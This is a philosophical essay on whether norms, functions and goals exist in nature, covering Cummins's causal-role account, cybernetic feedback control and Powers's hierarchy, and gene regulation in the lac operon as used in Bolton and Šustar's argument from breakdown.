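# Biological Regulation, Natural Norms and the Goals of Artificial Agents

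## What is meant by a norm in nature

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound with every beat. Biologists call the pumping its function and the sound a side effect. They also say that a heart that stops pumping has failed. Nobody talks this way about rocks or rivers. A river that dries up has changed, but it has not failed, because it had no function.

Philosophers call the difference normativity, the property of being subject to a standard that a thing can meet or fail to meet. The heart seems to have this property and the river seems to lack it. It is not obvious how that could be so, since physics and chemistry apply equally to rivers, beating hearts and stopped hearts. Either the standard that the stopped heart fails to meet is in some way part of nature, or people apply it when they study hearts. The question also arises for machines and computer programs, because people describe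 them as having goals and failing at them. Whatever gives the heart its standard may or may not be something that a machine could have.

A norm is a standard that a part or system can meet or fail to meet. A part's function is what it is for, as opposed to the other things it happens to do. A part malfunctions when it still has its function but fails to perform it. A goal is an end state that a whole system tends to reach or keep, from different starting points and despite disturbance, as a mammal keeps its body temperature steady in summer and winter.

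In this debate, naturalism is the requirement to explain functions and goals without appealing to a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) says naturalists look for non-mental facts about organisms and their traits that would make claims about purpose true. This excludes appeals to a divine craftsman who intended hearts to pump. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed other suspicions that naturalists have to answer, including that talk of purpose assumes a special life force or treats a future result (the pumping) as the cause of something that already exists (the heart).

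### Evaluating and prescribing

*Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations* (Bauer, 2015) illustrates how a norm differs from a description with the sentence "fire exits are unblocked". If somebody has blocked the exits, the sentence is wrong as a description, but as a rule it still stands and the exits are at fault. Similarly, biologists call a heart that does not pump blood defective, rather than treating it as an exception to the generalisation "hearts pump blood". An account of natural norms has to explain what justifies them in placing the fault in the heart.

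Prescriptive norms, such as a rule that fire exits be kept clear, concern what an agent ought to do, and an agent who ignores them may deserve blame. Evaluative norms only sort things into better and worse. A heart can be bad without having neglected any duty, and its badness does not by itself oblige anyone to act. A snake's venom gland works well when the venom is potent, but this gives nobody a reason to help the gland work. A surgeon does have a reason to repair a patient's heart, but the reason comes from the patient's welfare and the surgeon's obligations. The norms that philosophers claim to find in nature are mostly evaluative, and getting from "this organ is failing" to "someone ought to do something" requires a further premise.

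Bauer holds that a judgement that something falls short normally gives a reason to correct it, so a natural counterpart of a norm needs both a point from which things can deviate and some process that brings them back. He also warns against assuming that every norm comes from a function. An isolated village can have a standard pronunciation simply because learners copy fluent speakers. Newcomers deviate from this standard, but it need not serve any purpose.

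*Two Kinds of Biological Normativity* (Veit, 2023) draws a further distinction between the "objective" normativity of biological units, which covers function and pathology, and the "subjective" normativity of the organism as a subject. The bad heart falls under objective normativity, and whether the animal minds having it is a separate question.

### Three tests

An account that puts the heart's standard in nature has to do three things:

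- It has to separate functions from accidental effects (the accident test). Usefulness alone will not do this. Noses hold up spectacles, and heart sounds help doctors to diagnose disease, but neither effect is a function.
- It has to let a part malfunction and keep its function (the malfunction test). If a heart lost the function of pumping at the moment it stopped, it would no longer be failing at anything. A stone does not pump either.
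- It has to fix the standard without appeal to an observer's interests (the observer test).

The accident and malfunction tests are standard in the literature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not everyone accepts them. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters, for instance, deny that malfunction is an important part of how biologists ascribe functions. An account that fails the malfunction test might therefore still describe some biological explanations well, but it could not be the basis of a natural norm, because it must be possible to fall short of a norm.

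The observer test is a response to a challenge from the philosopher John Searle. Searle argued that when biologists discover a function, they discover only causes, and that the rest of the idea of a function comes from the value they already place on life and survival. He wrote that if people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. If Searle is right, no account of natural norms can pass the observer test.

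### Cummins's causal-role account

Robert Cummins gave the best-known account of function that makes no use of a natural standard. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) starts from a difficulty in Carl Hempel's work. Hempel had said that the function of the heartbeat is to circulate blood, not to produce heart sounds, because circulation is necessary for the "proper working" of the organism. Cummins objected that being in proper working order is just being able to perform one's functions properly, so the definition relies on the notion it is meant to explain.

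Defining "proper working" as being alive and healthy does not fit some cases. The sex organs of some salmon have a function, but performing it kills the fish. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that is not the function of adrenalin secretion. Defining proper working as contributing to the survival of the species does better, but Cummins thought that this also fails. If flying stopped helping pigeons to maintain their species, or even slightly harmed their chances, biologists would still say that the function of the wings is to enable pigeons to fly, and would still want to explain how the wings do it.

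Cummins concluded that a function does not have to serve any particular end. It only has to contribute to some capacity of a larger system that an investigator wants to explain. His definition comes to this. Let S be a system with some capacity G, and let A be an explanation of how S has that capacity. Relative to A, a part X has the function of doing F in S if and only if:

1. X is capable of doing F in S, and
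2. A explains S's capacity for G adequately and appropriately, and does so partly by citing X's capacity to do F.

In the usual example, S is the circulatory system, G is the transport of food, oxygen and waste, X is the heart and F is pumping. People explain an assembly line the same way. They break the capacity to produce a car into many simpler tasks, done in a certain order, and each worker's function is the task that the explanation assigns to that worker.

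This account has trouble with the accident test because the circulatory system has other capacities, including making noise. Each part contributes a sound, and the heart rate explains the tempo of the whole. Weber (2026) points out in *Causal Role Theories* that if the investigation aimed to understand the sound, the heart's function would be to make thumping noises. Cummins had raised this case himself. He answered that analysis into functions is worth more when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining a noise by smaller noises meets these conditions poorly, so talk of functions is strained there. He admitted that this makes the distinction a matter of degree, with no sharp line, and that philosophers may find the result disappointing.

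The answer deals fairly well with noises, and with another stock example, a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. It seems to deal less well with disease. A spreading tumour is an intricate process with many simpler parts, so it could score well on all of Cummins's scales, yet few people would say that a part of the body is for spreading the tumour. Some commentators see the account's coverage of such cases as a virtue, but Cummins's scales measure how much an explanation achieves, not what a part is for. At best, the account partly passes the accident test.

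Cummins's definition fails the malfunction test because condition 1 implies that a part that cannot do F does not have the function of doing F. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may be unable to circulate enough blood to keep the animal alive. On Cummins's definition, it then does not have that function, so its failure to circulate enough blood is not a malfunction. Cummins accepted this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Davies goes further and holds that natural traits cannot malfunction. On his view, people have seen many similar hearts, expect this one to behave likewise, and mistake their disappointed expectation for a fault in the organ.

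Others have tried to soften the result. Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that anatomists can recognise a malformed heart as a heart by its structure and ancestry, without mentioning its function. This is true, but recognising something as a heart does not show that it ought to pump. According to Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Brandon Conley has more recently proposed that an item malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. This gives a standard that a failing heart does not meet, but the standard depends on a comparison, and one can ask why what most hearts do should count as what this heart is for. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of working bodies do not use Cummins's notion of function as he first defined it, and that these explanations rely in part on an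 idea of normal or proper function.

Opinion divides most over the observer test. Cummins's account is usually read as failing it, since the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, defends a version of the account against this charge, and against Searle. He treats a function as a relation between a part, its activity, the system that contains it and a goal state. "The function of the heart is to pump" is incomplete until someone names the goal state, but "with respect to circulation, the function of the heart is to pump" is true whatever anybody values, and people's interests only determine which of these truths they investigate.

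This seems right, and it shows that a function can be relative to something without being subjective. But it does not give the heart a standard. The heart's function is to pump relative to circulation and to make a thumping sound relative to noise, if noise can count as a goal state. (Weber suggests that a goal state needs some stability, but he does not insist on it.) Both statements would then be objectively true, and neither would settle which function we should use to judge a heart that pumps efficiently but silently. Weber does not claim otherwise, and he doubts that biological functions involve any normativity beyond the fact that a disposition may fail to show itself.

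### Functions of parts and goals of wholes

One natural repair is to treat some goal states as special because they belong to the organism, as Dong and Piccinini do. They define a function as a trait type's regular contribution to one of the organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Neurons produce both signals and heat, but only the signals contribute to these goals in the right way, so only signalling is a function. On their account, a heart that cannot pump at the rate the body needs is malfunctioning.

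The repair depends on distinguishing the function of a part from the goal of a whole. In *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, Nahas and Sachs describe a shift of interest among philosophers of biology from functions to goals. A heart has a function but need not pursue anything, while a pigeon may pursue food and safety without having a function. Cummins thought that it makes sense to speak of an organism's function only when the organism is part of something larger, as a bee is part of a hive. This matters because of a regress he identified. If the heart's function is to contribute to a function of the body, then the body's function needs explaining in turn, and so on until there is no larger system to appeal to. A goal could stop the regress, provided that having a goal is not just having another function. But an account of goals must then explain why survival is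 a goal of the pigeon and death is not, given that every pigeon reaches death from any starting point and despite all disturbance.

It is easy to say what part of an artefact is for when someone designed it for a purpose. A sundial's maker adds an upright piece, the gnomon, to cast a shadow that tells the time. Birds can also sit on the gnomon, but that is an accident, because nobody built it for them. Cummins allowed that, in view of a designer's intention, one may say that a device has the function of preventing accidents even if it cannot prevent any. Use can also give an object a function. In another of his examples, a stone falls by chance onto an old mosaic, and telling the time becomes its function because local people use its shadow to do so for centuries.

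Artefacts therefore pass the accident and malfunction tests but fail the observer test, because the standard comes from a designer or a user. A goal set in this way is derivative, whereas an intrinsic goal would belong to a system because of what the system is. The contrast goes back to Plato, whose divine Craftsman made living things after an external model of the good, and Aristotle, who placed the end of an organism's development within the organism. A naturalist who wants intrinsic goals has to find something in the organism, or in its past, that can set the standard in place of a designer's intention.

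There are four main candidates for what a norm in nature is. In feedback control, a system has a reference value and corrects itself when it drifts from it, as a thermostat does. In self-maintenance, a living body must keep producing the conditions it needs to exist, and each part does well or badly according to what it currently contributes to them. In sign use, studied in biosemiotics and in Terrence Deacon's work on the origins of meaning, an organism takes one thing as a sign of another, and so can perhaps take it wrongly. The fourth candidate is selection history. On the selected-effects account, hearts are for pumping because natural selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped.

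## Feedback control as an explanation of purpose

A room thermostat is the standard example of feedback control. Somebody sets it to 20 degrees, and it keeps the room close to that temperature on cold days and mild ones, with the windows open or shut. Engineers can fully explain this seemingly goal-directed behavior without supposing that the thermostat has a mind. If the goals of organisms work in the same way, a standard in nature could be no more mysterious than the thermostat's setting.

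### How the loop works

The loop has four parts:

- A sensor measures the temperature of the room.
- A stored setting, the reference value, stands for the temperature to be reached, here 20 degrees.
- A comparator subtracts the measured temperature from the reference value. The difference is the error.
- An effector, here the heating, acts to reduce the error.

The warmer air changes what the sensor measures, which closes the loop. Engineers call this feedback negative because the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback adds to a signal, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the noise grows into a howl.

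Many household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the heating can run at any strength. Suppose that cold weather would cool the room by 6 degrees, from 20 to 14, if the heating did nothing. Under proportional control, the strength of the heating depends on the current error. With a gain of 5, each degree of error produces 5 degrees of warming. Let e be the error that remains once the room has settled. It equals the 6 degrees of cooling minus the warming:

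e = 6 − 5e, so e = 6/(1 + 5) = 1

The room settles at 19 degrees, where the error of 1 degree, multiplied by the gain, produces 5 degrees of warming. It cannot settle at 20, because the heating would shut off and the room would cool again. A higher gain shrinks the error (a gain of 59 leaves a tenth of a degree) but never removes it.

Integral control can remove the remaining error because it makes the heating depend on the sum of past errors. If the controller raises the heating by half the current error at regular intervals, and the room responds fully before the next check, an initial error of 6 degrees leads to 3 degrees of heating and leaves an error of 3. At the next check the heating rises to 4.5 degrees and the error falls to 1.5, then to 0.75, and so on. The heating keeps rising while the room is too cold and stops changing only when the error is zero. By then the accumulated increases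 provide the full 6 degrees of warming, and the controller needs no current error to maintain it.

Correcting too strongly makes the error grow. If the controller changed its output by 2.5 times the error at each check, and could cool as well as heat, the room would swing from 6 degrees too cold to 9 degrees too warm, then to 13.5 degrees too cold.

A thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature without measuring the weather. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, points out that anyone who tried to explain its output by its input would find no consistent relation. The room temperature hardly changes while the heating bill varies a great deal, because the heating depends on disturbances, such as the weather, that the thermostat does not sense.

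The difference between the setting and the current temperature drives the heating, and both exist now. This also addresses one of the suspicions Mayr listed, that talk of purpose can seem to make a future state, the warm room, the cause of burning fuel now. Gary Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes the same point about a car's cruise control, and argues that building a house or writing a book could work by the same principle, with far more complicated machinery.

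### The theory of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used negative feedback to give purpose a scientific meaning. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

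The paper classifies behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside and ignores the object's internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Not all machines meet this definition. A clock has a use, but its movement is not directed to any particular final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does meet the definition, because its mechanism steers it towards the target.

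Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining error controls what the object does. They also claimed, more broadly, that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because an object needs some signals from its goal to reach it. This is hard to reconcile with their own example of a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Even if the snake used signals from the frog before it struck, it is not reducing an error as it moves, so acting for a purpose cannot consist only of correcting errors.

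The paper's most striking evidence comes from a movement disorder. People with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, may show no obvious problem at rest. But when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills, much as the room swings from too cold to too warm. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the hand's movement to that of a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, and then overshoots further the other way. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The comparison is good reason to think that reaching for a glass uses feedback, though the purpose of drinking might involve more than the feedback that guides the hand.

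### A marble, a cup of coffee and a missing bone

Other writers looked for signs of goal-directedness that did not depend on one kind of mechanism. In 1950 the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed, roughly, that an action is directed to a goal if it would have changed to suit different circumstances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel used two criteria, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the capacity to reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence is the tendency to keep heading for that state despite disturbance. A pigeon shows both when it changes its route to avoid a storm and continues home.

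A system can converge on an end state without having that state as a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if pushed away, but nobody thinks the marble is trying to get there. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, calls this convergence "directionality" and argues that the final state is not a goal, because it is an effect of the process and plays no causal role in it.

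The 1943 paper can exclude the marble as passive, since its energy comes from gravity or from the push. But it can't exclude a hot cup of coffee for that reason, because the coffee supplies its own energy as it cools to room temperature. It cools to that temperature however hot it starts, and does so again if someone reheats it. It also loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the room's, so in a sense the remaining "error" controls what it does.

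The coffee has no separate part that measures the difference. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of cybernetics, describes the loop as a path for signals and treats energy as irrelevant. Such signals can be wrong, as when a faulty sensor registers 25 degrees in a room at 15 and the heating stays off. The coffee has no sensor, so it cannot go wrong in this way. Nagel likewise required the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. An engineer can cut the thermostat's wire and run the heating in a hot room, but nobody can vary the force that returns the marble without changing the marble's position or the bowl.

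This seems to be the right way to exclude the marble, but it undermines the attempt to define purpose by outward behaviour. From outside, the coffee and a thermostat may both simply approach a temperature. To tell them apart, we need to know something about what is inside, or do experiments that interfere with it.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler asked how a missing object can be the goal of a search. A dog may dig purposefully for a bone that someone has already taken away. The 1943 definition describes a goal as a relation to another object and requires signals from the goal, but here there is no bone to be related to or to send signals.

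The best reply is to locate the goal inside the dog. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that setting even if the heating is broken and the room never reaches it. Similarly, the dog could have an internal reference value for finding a bone, and keep digging because what it perceives does not match that value. The dog can then have a goal even when its search cannot succeed. This account must still explain why a state of the dog's brain concerns bones in particular.

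### Whether the reference value is the right one

Feedback control does well on the accident test. A cruise control system opposes changes in the car's speed, but not the changes it causes in fuel consumption and engine noise. The engineer William T. Powers used this difference to find out what an organism is controlling, by disturbing something and seeing whether the organism resists. In Cziko's example, a man is walking down the street, perhaps for exercise. If he accepts a lift, exercise was probably not his goal.

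The malfunction test is harder. A room at 14 degrees objectively falls short of a setting of 20, but the setting can also be wrong. In a fever, the body raises its reference temperature, which is why people shiver and reach for blankets when they are already hotter than usual. The extra heat helps the immune system fight the infection. The desert iguana, which cannot warm itself from within, gets a similar benefit by moving closer to a heat lamp.

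Suppose a brain injury raised a healthy animal's reference temperature by the same amount. The animal would shiver in the same way and maintain its new temperature equally well. We would want to call the fever a useful response and the injury's effect a fault, but the two loops have the same reference value and both correct their errors. Nothing in either loop makes its reference value the right one; the difference is in what the extra heat does for the animal.

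We can call an artefact's setting wrong if it is not what the user wanted. In 1953, the philosopher Hans Jonas used a related point against cybernetics. He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking ships, but it has no purpose of its own, however well it steers. In Jonas's view, an animal that hunts does have a purpose, because it needs food to go on living and this need connects its senses to its movements. The torpedo has no need like hunger connecting its sensors to its rudder.

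The cyberneticist's best reply starts from an example that Rosenblueth and Wiener gave in 1950, in answer to an earlier critic, Richard Taylor. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or a mechanism is driving. In both cases the car swerves when the man swerves, and he has the same reason to run.

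A cyberneticist could add that a purpose can come from outside and still be one's own. People get their appetites from their genes and many of their ambitions from their parents, and we still say the ambitions are theirs. So even though an engineer installed the torpedo's goal, that does not by itself show that the goal is not the torpedo's own.

This reply partly succeeds. It shows that behaviour can be directed at a target regardless of what directs it, and that Jonas cannot base his argument on where a goal came from. But Jonas also appeals to need, which the car example does not address. If the man escapes, the human driver has failed at something he was trying to do, whereas the mechanical car has failed its designer, and it is unclear whether it has failed in any other way.

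### Powers's hierarchy

Powers thought both psychologists and early cyberneticists had misunderstood feedback in living things. His central claim was that organisms control what they perceive by varying what they do. A driver who keeps to 65 miles an hour is controlling the speedometer reading she sees, and she moves her foot however she needs to in order to keep it there.

A thermostat's user sets its reference value, but a driver sets her own target speed. A passenger can ask her to slow down, but she may speed up instead. According to Yin, the chief difference between organisms and existing man-made control systems is that an organism's reference signals are its own.

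To explain where these signals come from, Powers proposed that control loops form a hierarchy. The lowest loops act on the muscles. A higher loop compares its own perception with its reference value, but its output serves as the reference value for the loops below. In *Living Control Systems*, Powers gives the example of a runner who adjusts his intended speed to control what place he finishes in. His running speed is therefore both a purpose and a means to a further purpose.

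A reference value can be wrong relative to a higher one in the hierarchy. If the runner sets a pace that leaves him too exhausted to finish, the pace is wrong relative to his aim of finishing well. Powers also thought that conflict destroys control. Two loops with different reference values for the same quantity work against each other, so a reference value can also be bad because it interferes with other loops.

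But each of these judgements relies on some further reference value. Cziko traces the chain upwards for a man buying a newspaper. He wants the paper to check share prices, he checks them to build up wealth, and he wants wealth so that he can retire at sixty. If he keeps being asked why, eventually he can only answer "because". This chain of goals leads to the same regress that Cummins found in functions.

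Powers ended the chain with inborn "intrinsic reference signals". At the lowest levels they fix things like blood acidity and brainstem temperature, and he speculated that at the highest they might set the terms in which people judge things beautiful or orderly. This explains how an organism could have goals that nobody chose for it, but it does not yet answer Jonas, because a machine can have the same arrangement. The computer that runs a large building may set each room's temperature to meet a target for the whole building's energy use, and a manufacturer can seal that target inside the computer where no user can reach it. The target is then internal and built in from the start, like the intrinsic signals, but that hardly seems to make it the computer's own.

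W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and leading cyberneticist, gave a more promising answer. He had earlier tried to define adaptive behaviour in terms of stable equilibrium maintained by feedback loops, as Drack and Pouvreau (2015) recount in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he identified what he called essential variables, which are quantities, such as blood sugar and body temperature, that must stay within certain limits for the animal to survive. On this view, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits.

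Ashby's proposal gives a reason to call some reference values wrong even when a loop maintains them perfectly. If the injured brain holds the body at a temperature that will kill it, the setting is bad for the animal. The proposal also distinguishes the animal from the thermostat, which can keep working in a room at 10 degrees or 30. But the standard now comes from what the animal needs to stay alive, and feedback is only one way of meeting it. A tortoise's shell also helps keep the tortoise alive, but it has no sensor or reference value.

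## Regulation inside the cell and the argument from breakdown

A bacterium, too, must keep its internal conditions within limits to stay alive, though it has no brain to set its reference values. It can make thousands of kinds of protein, but it has neither the room nor the energy to make all of them all the time. Biologists call the adjustment of such processes regulation, or dysregulation when it goes wrong. The word "regulation" therefore seems to imply a standard, and some philosophers think this can explain how norms arise in a physical world.

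### A stricter meaning of regulation

Biologists apply the word "regulation" to feedback loops, genetic switches and almost anything else that keeps a living thing stable. Bich, Mossio and colleagues proposed a narrower definition in *Biological regulation* (2016). A cell is built and repaired by processes such as the reactions that turn food into new enzymes and membrane. Bich and colleagues call these processes, together with the structures that channel them, the cell's constitutive regime. In their definition, regulation occurs when a separate subsystem responds to particular conditions by changing how the constitutive regime runs.

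The definition has five conditions:

1. The cell itself makes the regulatory subsystem.
2. The subsystem is "dynamically decoupled" from the constitutive regime. The cell produces it, but what it does at any moment does not depend on how fast the cell is producing it.
3. A specific change inside or outside the cell activates the subsystem. A change in the amount of the subsystem does not count.
4. The subsystem switches the constitutive regime from one way of running to another.
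5. The new way of running copes with the change.

The chemoton, a model of a minimal cell designed by the chemical engineer Tibor Gánti, shows how a system can work without decoupling. It consists of three cycles of reactions. One is its metabolism, another copies a template molecule and the third makes the membrane. The cycles supply each other with materials, so a shortage in one slows the others. In simulations the chemoton adjusts to changes in its food supply, although no part of it is dedicated to making the adjustment. Bich and colleagues call this dynamic stability.

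They also distinguish regulation from robustness and homeostasis. Robustness is the capacity to keep functioning despite disturbance, and both dynamic stability and regulation contribute to it. Homeostasis means holding some variable steady. Regulation usually produces a change instead, such as a switch from one food to another, though that change may help keep other variables steady.

Negative feedback does not count as regulation on this definition either. In many reaction chains, the end product binds to an early enzyme and slows it down, so the product does not pile up. Bich and colleagues call this a borderline case but class it as dynamic stability. The only controller in the loop is the enzyme, which also carries out a step in the chain, and everything in the loop depends directly on the concentrations of everything else.

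Perhaps few things outside organisms meet the definition. Leite, de Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation in ecological systems*, surveyed how ecologists use the word "regulation" and found no study that proposed a dedicated regulatory subsystem in an ecosystem. Ecologists attributed regulation either to individual organisms or to disturbances spreading through the whole network.

### One constraint acting on another

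An enzyme is a constraint, a structure that channels a process without being used up. It speeds up a reaction and is unchanged when the reaction is over. The simplest way to modulate the reaction is to act on the enzyme.

Kinases do this. A kinase is an enzyme that attaches a phosphate group to another molecule, often a protein. If that protein is itself an enzyme, the phosphate can change its shape and make it more or less active. In muscle, the enzyme glycogen phosphorylase releases sugar from glycogen, the body's store of carbohydrate. Another enzyme, phosphorylase kinase, attaches a phosphate to glycogen phosphorylase and makes it more active, and a third enzyme later removes the phosphate. The kinase never touches the glycogen. It is a constraint that acts on another constraint, an arrangement that Bich and colleagues call second-order control. (Swimming bacteria also use phosphate groups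 to control their changes of direction.)

Phosphorylase kinase is a plausible regulator because it is sensitive to conditions. It responds to adrenaline and to the calcium that makes a muscle contract, so the muscle gets more sugar when it is working. A kinase that attached phosphates at random would still act on other constraints, but it would not regulate anything.

### The lac operon

The classic case of regulation is the lac operon, a group of neighbouring genes in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod published their account of how the cell controls these genes. The genes code for proteins that the cell needs to take in and digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Glucose is a more efficient food, so these proteins are worth making only when the cell has lactose and no glucose.

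Two proteins attach to the DNA near these genes and control whether the cell uses them:

- The repressor blocks the genes. When there is no lactose, it sits on a stretch of DNA called the operator and stops the cell's copying enzyme from reading the genes. When lactose enters the cell, some of it turns into a closely related sugar, the inducer. The inducer binds to the repressor and changes its shape, and the repressor lets go of the DNA.
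- The activator, known as CAP, helps the copying enzyme to start, which it does poorly on its own. CAP attaches to the DNA only when it has bound a small molecule called cyclic AMP. The level of cyclic AMP is high when glucose is absent and falls when glucose is present, so it acts as the glucose signal.

Each combination of sugars therefore has its own result:

| Sugars present | Repressor | CAP | What the cell does |
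|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose only | On the DNA | Off the DNA | Uses glucose and keeps the lactose genes off |
| Glucose and lactose | Off the DNA | Off the DNA | Uses glucose and makes very little of the lactose proteins |
| Lactose only | Off the DNA | On the DNA | Makes the lactose proteins and uses lactose |
| Neither | On the DNA | On the DNA | Keeps the lactose genes off and needs another food |

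Even when the lactose genes are off, the cell always has a few copies of the lactose proteins, because the repressor sometimes falls away from the DNA for a moment. Without these proteins, the first lactose could not get in and remove the repressor.

Bich and colleagues argue that the system meets all five of their conditions. The cell makes the repressor and CAP. It keeps only about four copies of the repressor, and the switch works because their shape changes, while their number stays about the same. The sugars activate the switch, and the cell stays fed by changing from one food to the other.

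Lactose turns the genes on by removing an inhibitor. Jost (2021), in *Biology, geometry and information*, sees this as a general pattern in living things. Genes tend to become active, and cells tend to multiply, unless something stops them. If they all did so at once, it would cause chaos, so they are normally inhibited, and a signal lifts the inhibition where the situation requires it.

### Why the signal is chemically arbitrary

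Monod saw that lactose controls the lactose genes because of the structure of the repressor protein, not because of something in the chemistry of lactose. The repressor has one site that binds the inducer and a separate site that binds the DNA. What happens at one site affects the other only because of the way this protein folds. (Proteins that work like this are called allosteric.) A different repressor could have put the same genes under the control of a different molecule, or put other genes under the control of lactose.

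An inducer can work even if the cell can't digest it. Laboratories often use IPTG, a synthetic molecule that resembles the natural inducer closely enough to release the repressor from the DNA. The cell then makes large amounts of the proteins for digesting lactose, but it can't digest IPTG and gets no food from it.

Monod called this "gratuity". Loison, in *De la nécessité au hasard et à la finalité*, traces how Monod introduced the term in the early 1950s for certain experimental conditions and gradually came to treat gratuity as an attribute of living things. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), Monod argued that the link between a signal and the reaction it controls is useful to the organism but chemically arbitrary, so natural selection could connect almost any signal to almost any reaction. Once a cell has a particular repressor, however, the way that repressor responds to a particular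 molecule is not arbitrary.

### Bolton and Šustar's argument

In 2022 the philosophers Derek Bolton and Predrag Šustar used this kind of biology to explain how there can be norms in a physical world. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Regulatory relations are causal. The arrival of lactose, for example, causes the cell to make the lactose proteins.
2. The energy exchanges that physics and chemistry describe do not fix these relations.
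3. The relations depend on fragile molecular structures.
4. They can therefore break down, even though the laws of physics and chemistry never do.
5. When they break down, the result is dysregulation, which is a real failure.

It follows that living things are subject to norms, although nothing in them violates a physical law. Bolton (2023), in *A revitalized biopsychosocial model*, gives a shorter version of the argument as part of a theory of medicine. He says that biology, unlike physics and chemistry, can distinguish health from disease because regulatory mechanisms can break down.

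Earlier writers on biological norms had mostly discussed information, since a cell can copy or read a gene wrongly. Bolton and Šustar prefer to start from regulation, because it covers much more than the genetic code and they think its relation to physics is easier to see. A repressor is a physical object that affects a physical process, whereas it is harder to say what sort of thing a message in a gene is. Jost's work suggests a further reason, which is that information may matter in biology because regulation requires it. He argues that the only information relevant to a living thing is what it needs for control. A virus, for example, carries the information it needs to enter a cell and redirect the cell's metabolism, but no information about how that metabolism works.

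Bolton and Šustar broadly agree with the 2016 definition, but they doubt there is a sharp line between regulation and other kinds of control. Their doubt seems justified, because the difference looks like one of degree. Bich and colleagues say that a regulator cannot respond directly to the concentration of a metabolite, or it would be no different from the rest of the network. But CAP responds to the concentration of cyclic AMP, and the inducer binds to the repressor in much the same way as an end product binds to the enzyme it slows. Unlike that enzyme, the repressor has no other role in the cell's metabolism. Still, the lactose proteins break down the sugar that keeps the repressor away, so here too the output affects the controller.

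Whether a part is a regulator also seems to make little difference to whether its breakdown is a failure. Some people inherit a form of the enzyme PRPP synthetase that its end products don't slow properly, so they produce too much uric acid and develop gout. This enzyme is not a regulator on the strict definition, yet its defect looks as much like a failure as a broken repressor does. The same is true of a heart with a hole in it. If breakdown can show that there are norms in nature, it should be able to do so for many parts that regulate nothing.

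### From breaking down to failing

Good evidence supports the first premise. The Collège de France Newsletter's *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2012) reprints part of Jacob's Nobel lecture, in which he describes mutant bacteria that make the lactose proteins all the time. As his model predicted, the mutations damaged either the gene for the repressor or the operator, where the repressor would normally attach. Altering either part stops lactose from controlling the genes, which is what we would expect if the relation is causal.

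*The biopsychosocial model* recounts how Bolton and his co-author Gillett compared the cell to a factory whose gates and conveyors manage the manufacturing process. A valve that lets hydrogen into a tank doesn't change how much heat each gram can produce, but it does affect whether the reaction happens. That seems to be enough for the first premise, despite the possible objection that the chemical reactions already do all the causing.

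The second premise is true only if it means that the general laws of physics and chemistry leave open which signals control which reactions. Monod's point about gratuity shows that they do. But they don't leave open what a given repressor will do when the inducer arrives. The repressor lets go of the DNA because the inducer weakens its hold, and this is a change in binding energy like any other. The premise therefore shows only that the pairing of signals with reactions could have been different. The course of the Danube could also have been different, since it depends on the landscape as well as the laws of physics, but it doesn't follow that the river has a correct course.

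Adding fragility does not produce a norm. A glacier sometimes blocks a valley and holds back a lake. When the water is deep enough, it can lift the ice and drain away underneath, and the ice may then settle and seal the valley again. This ice dam causally influences the flow of water, much as a valve does. General physical laws alone do not determine whether this valley has a dam, or how deep the water must be to lift it. The dam is also fragile, and a few warm summers could destroy it. Premises 1 to 4 seem as true of the dam as of the repressor, yet nobody would say the dam had failed when it melted.

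Bolton and Šustar could reply that the ice dam does not regulate the lake, because it does not serve anything. The 2016 definition would also exclude it, since the glacier is not a living system that makes a subsystem to help it cope. This reply is fair, but it changes the argument. Bolton describes regulatory mechanisms as "maintaining functions", and if a regulator must have a function, the standard comes from that function. Premises 2 to 4 then explain only how something can fall short of a standard at all. A repressor can stop repressing, but nothing can fall short of the conservation of energy, which has no exceptions.

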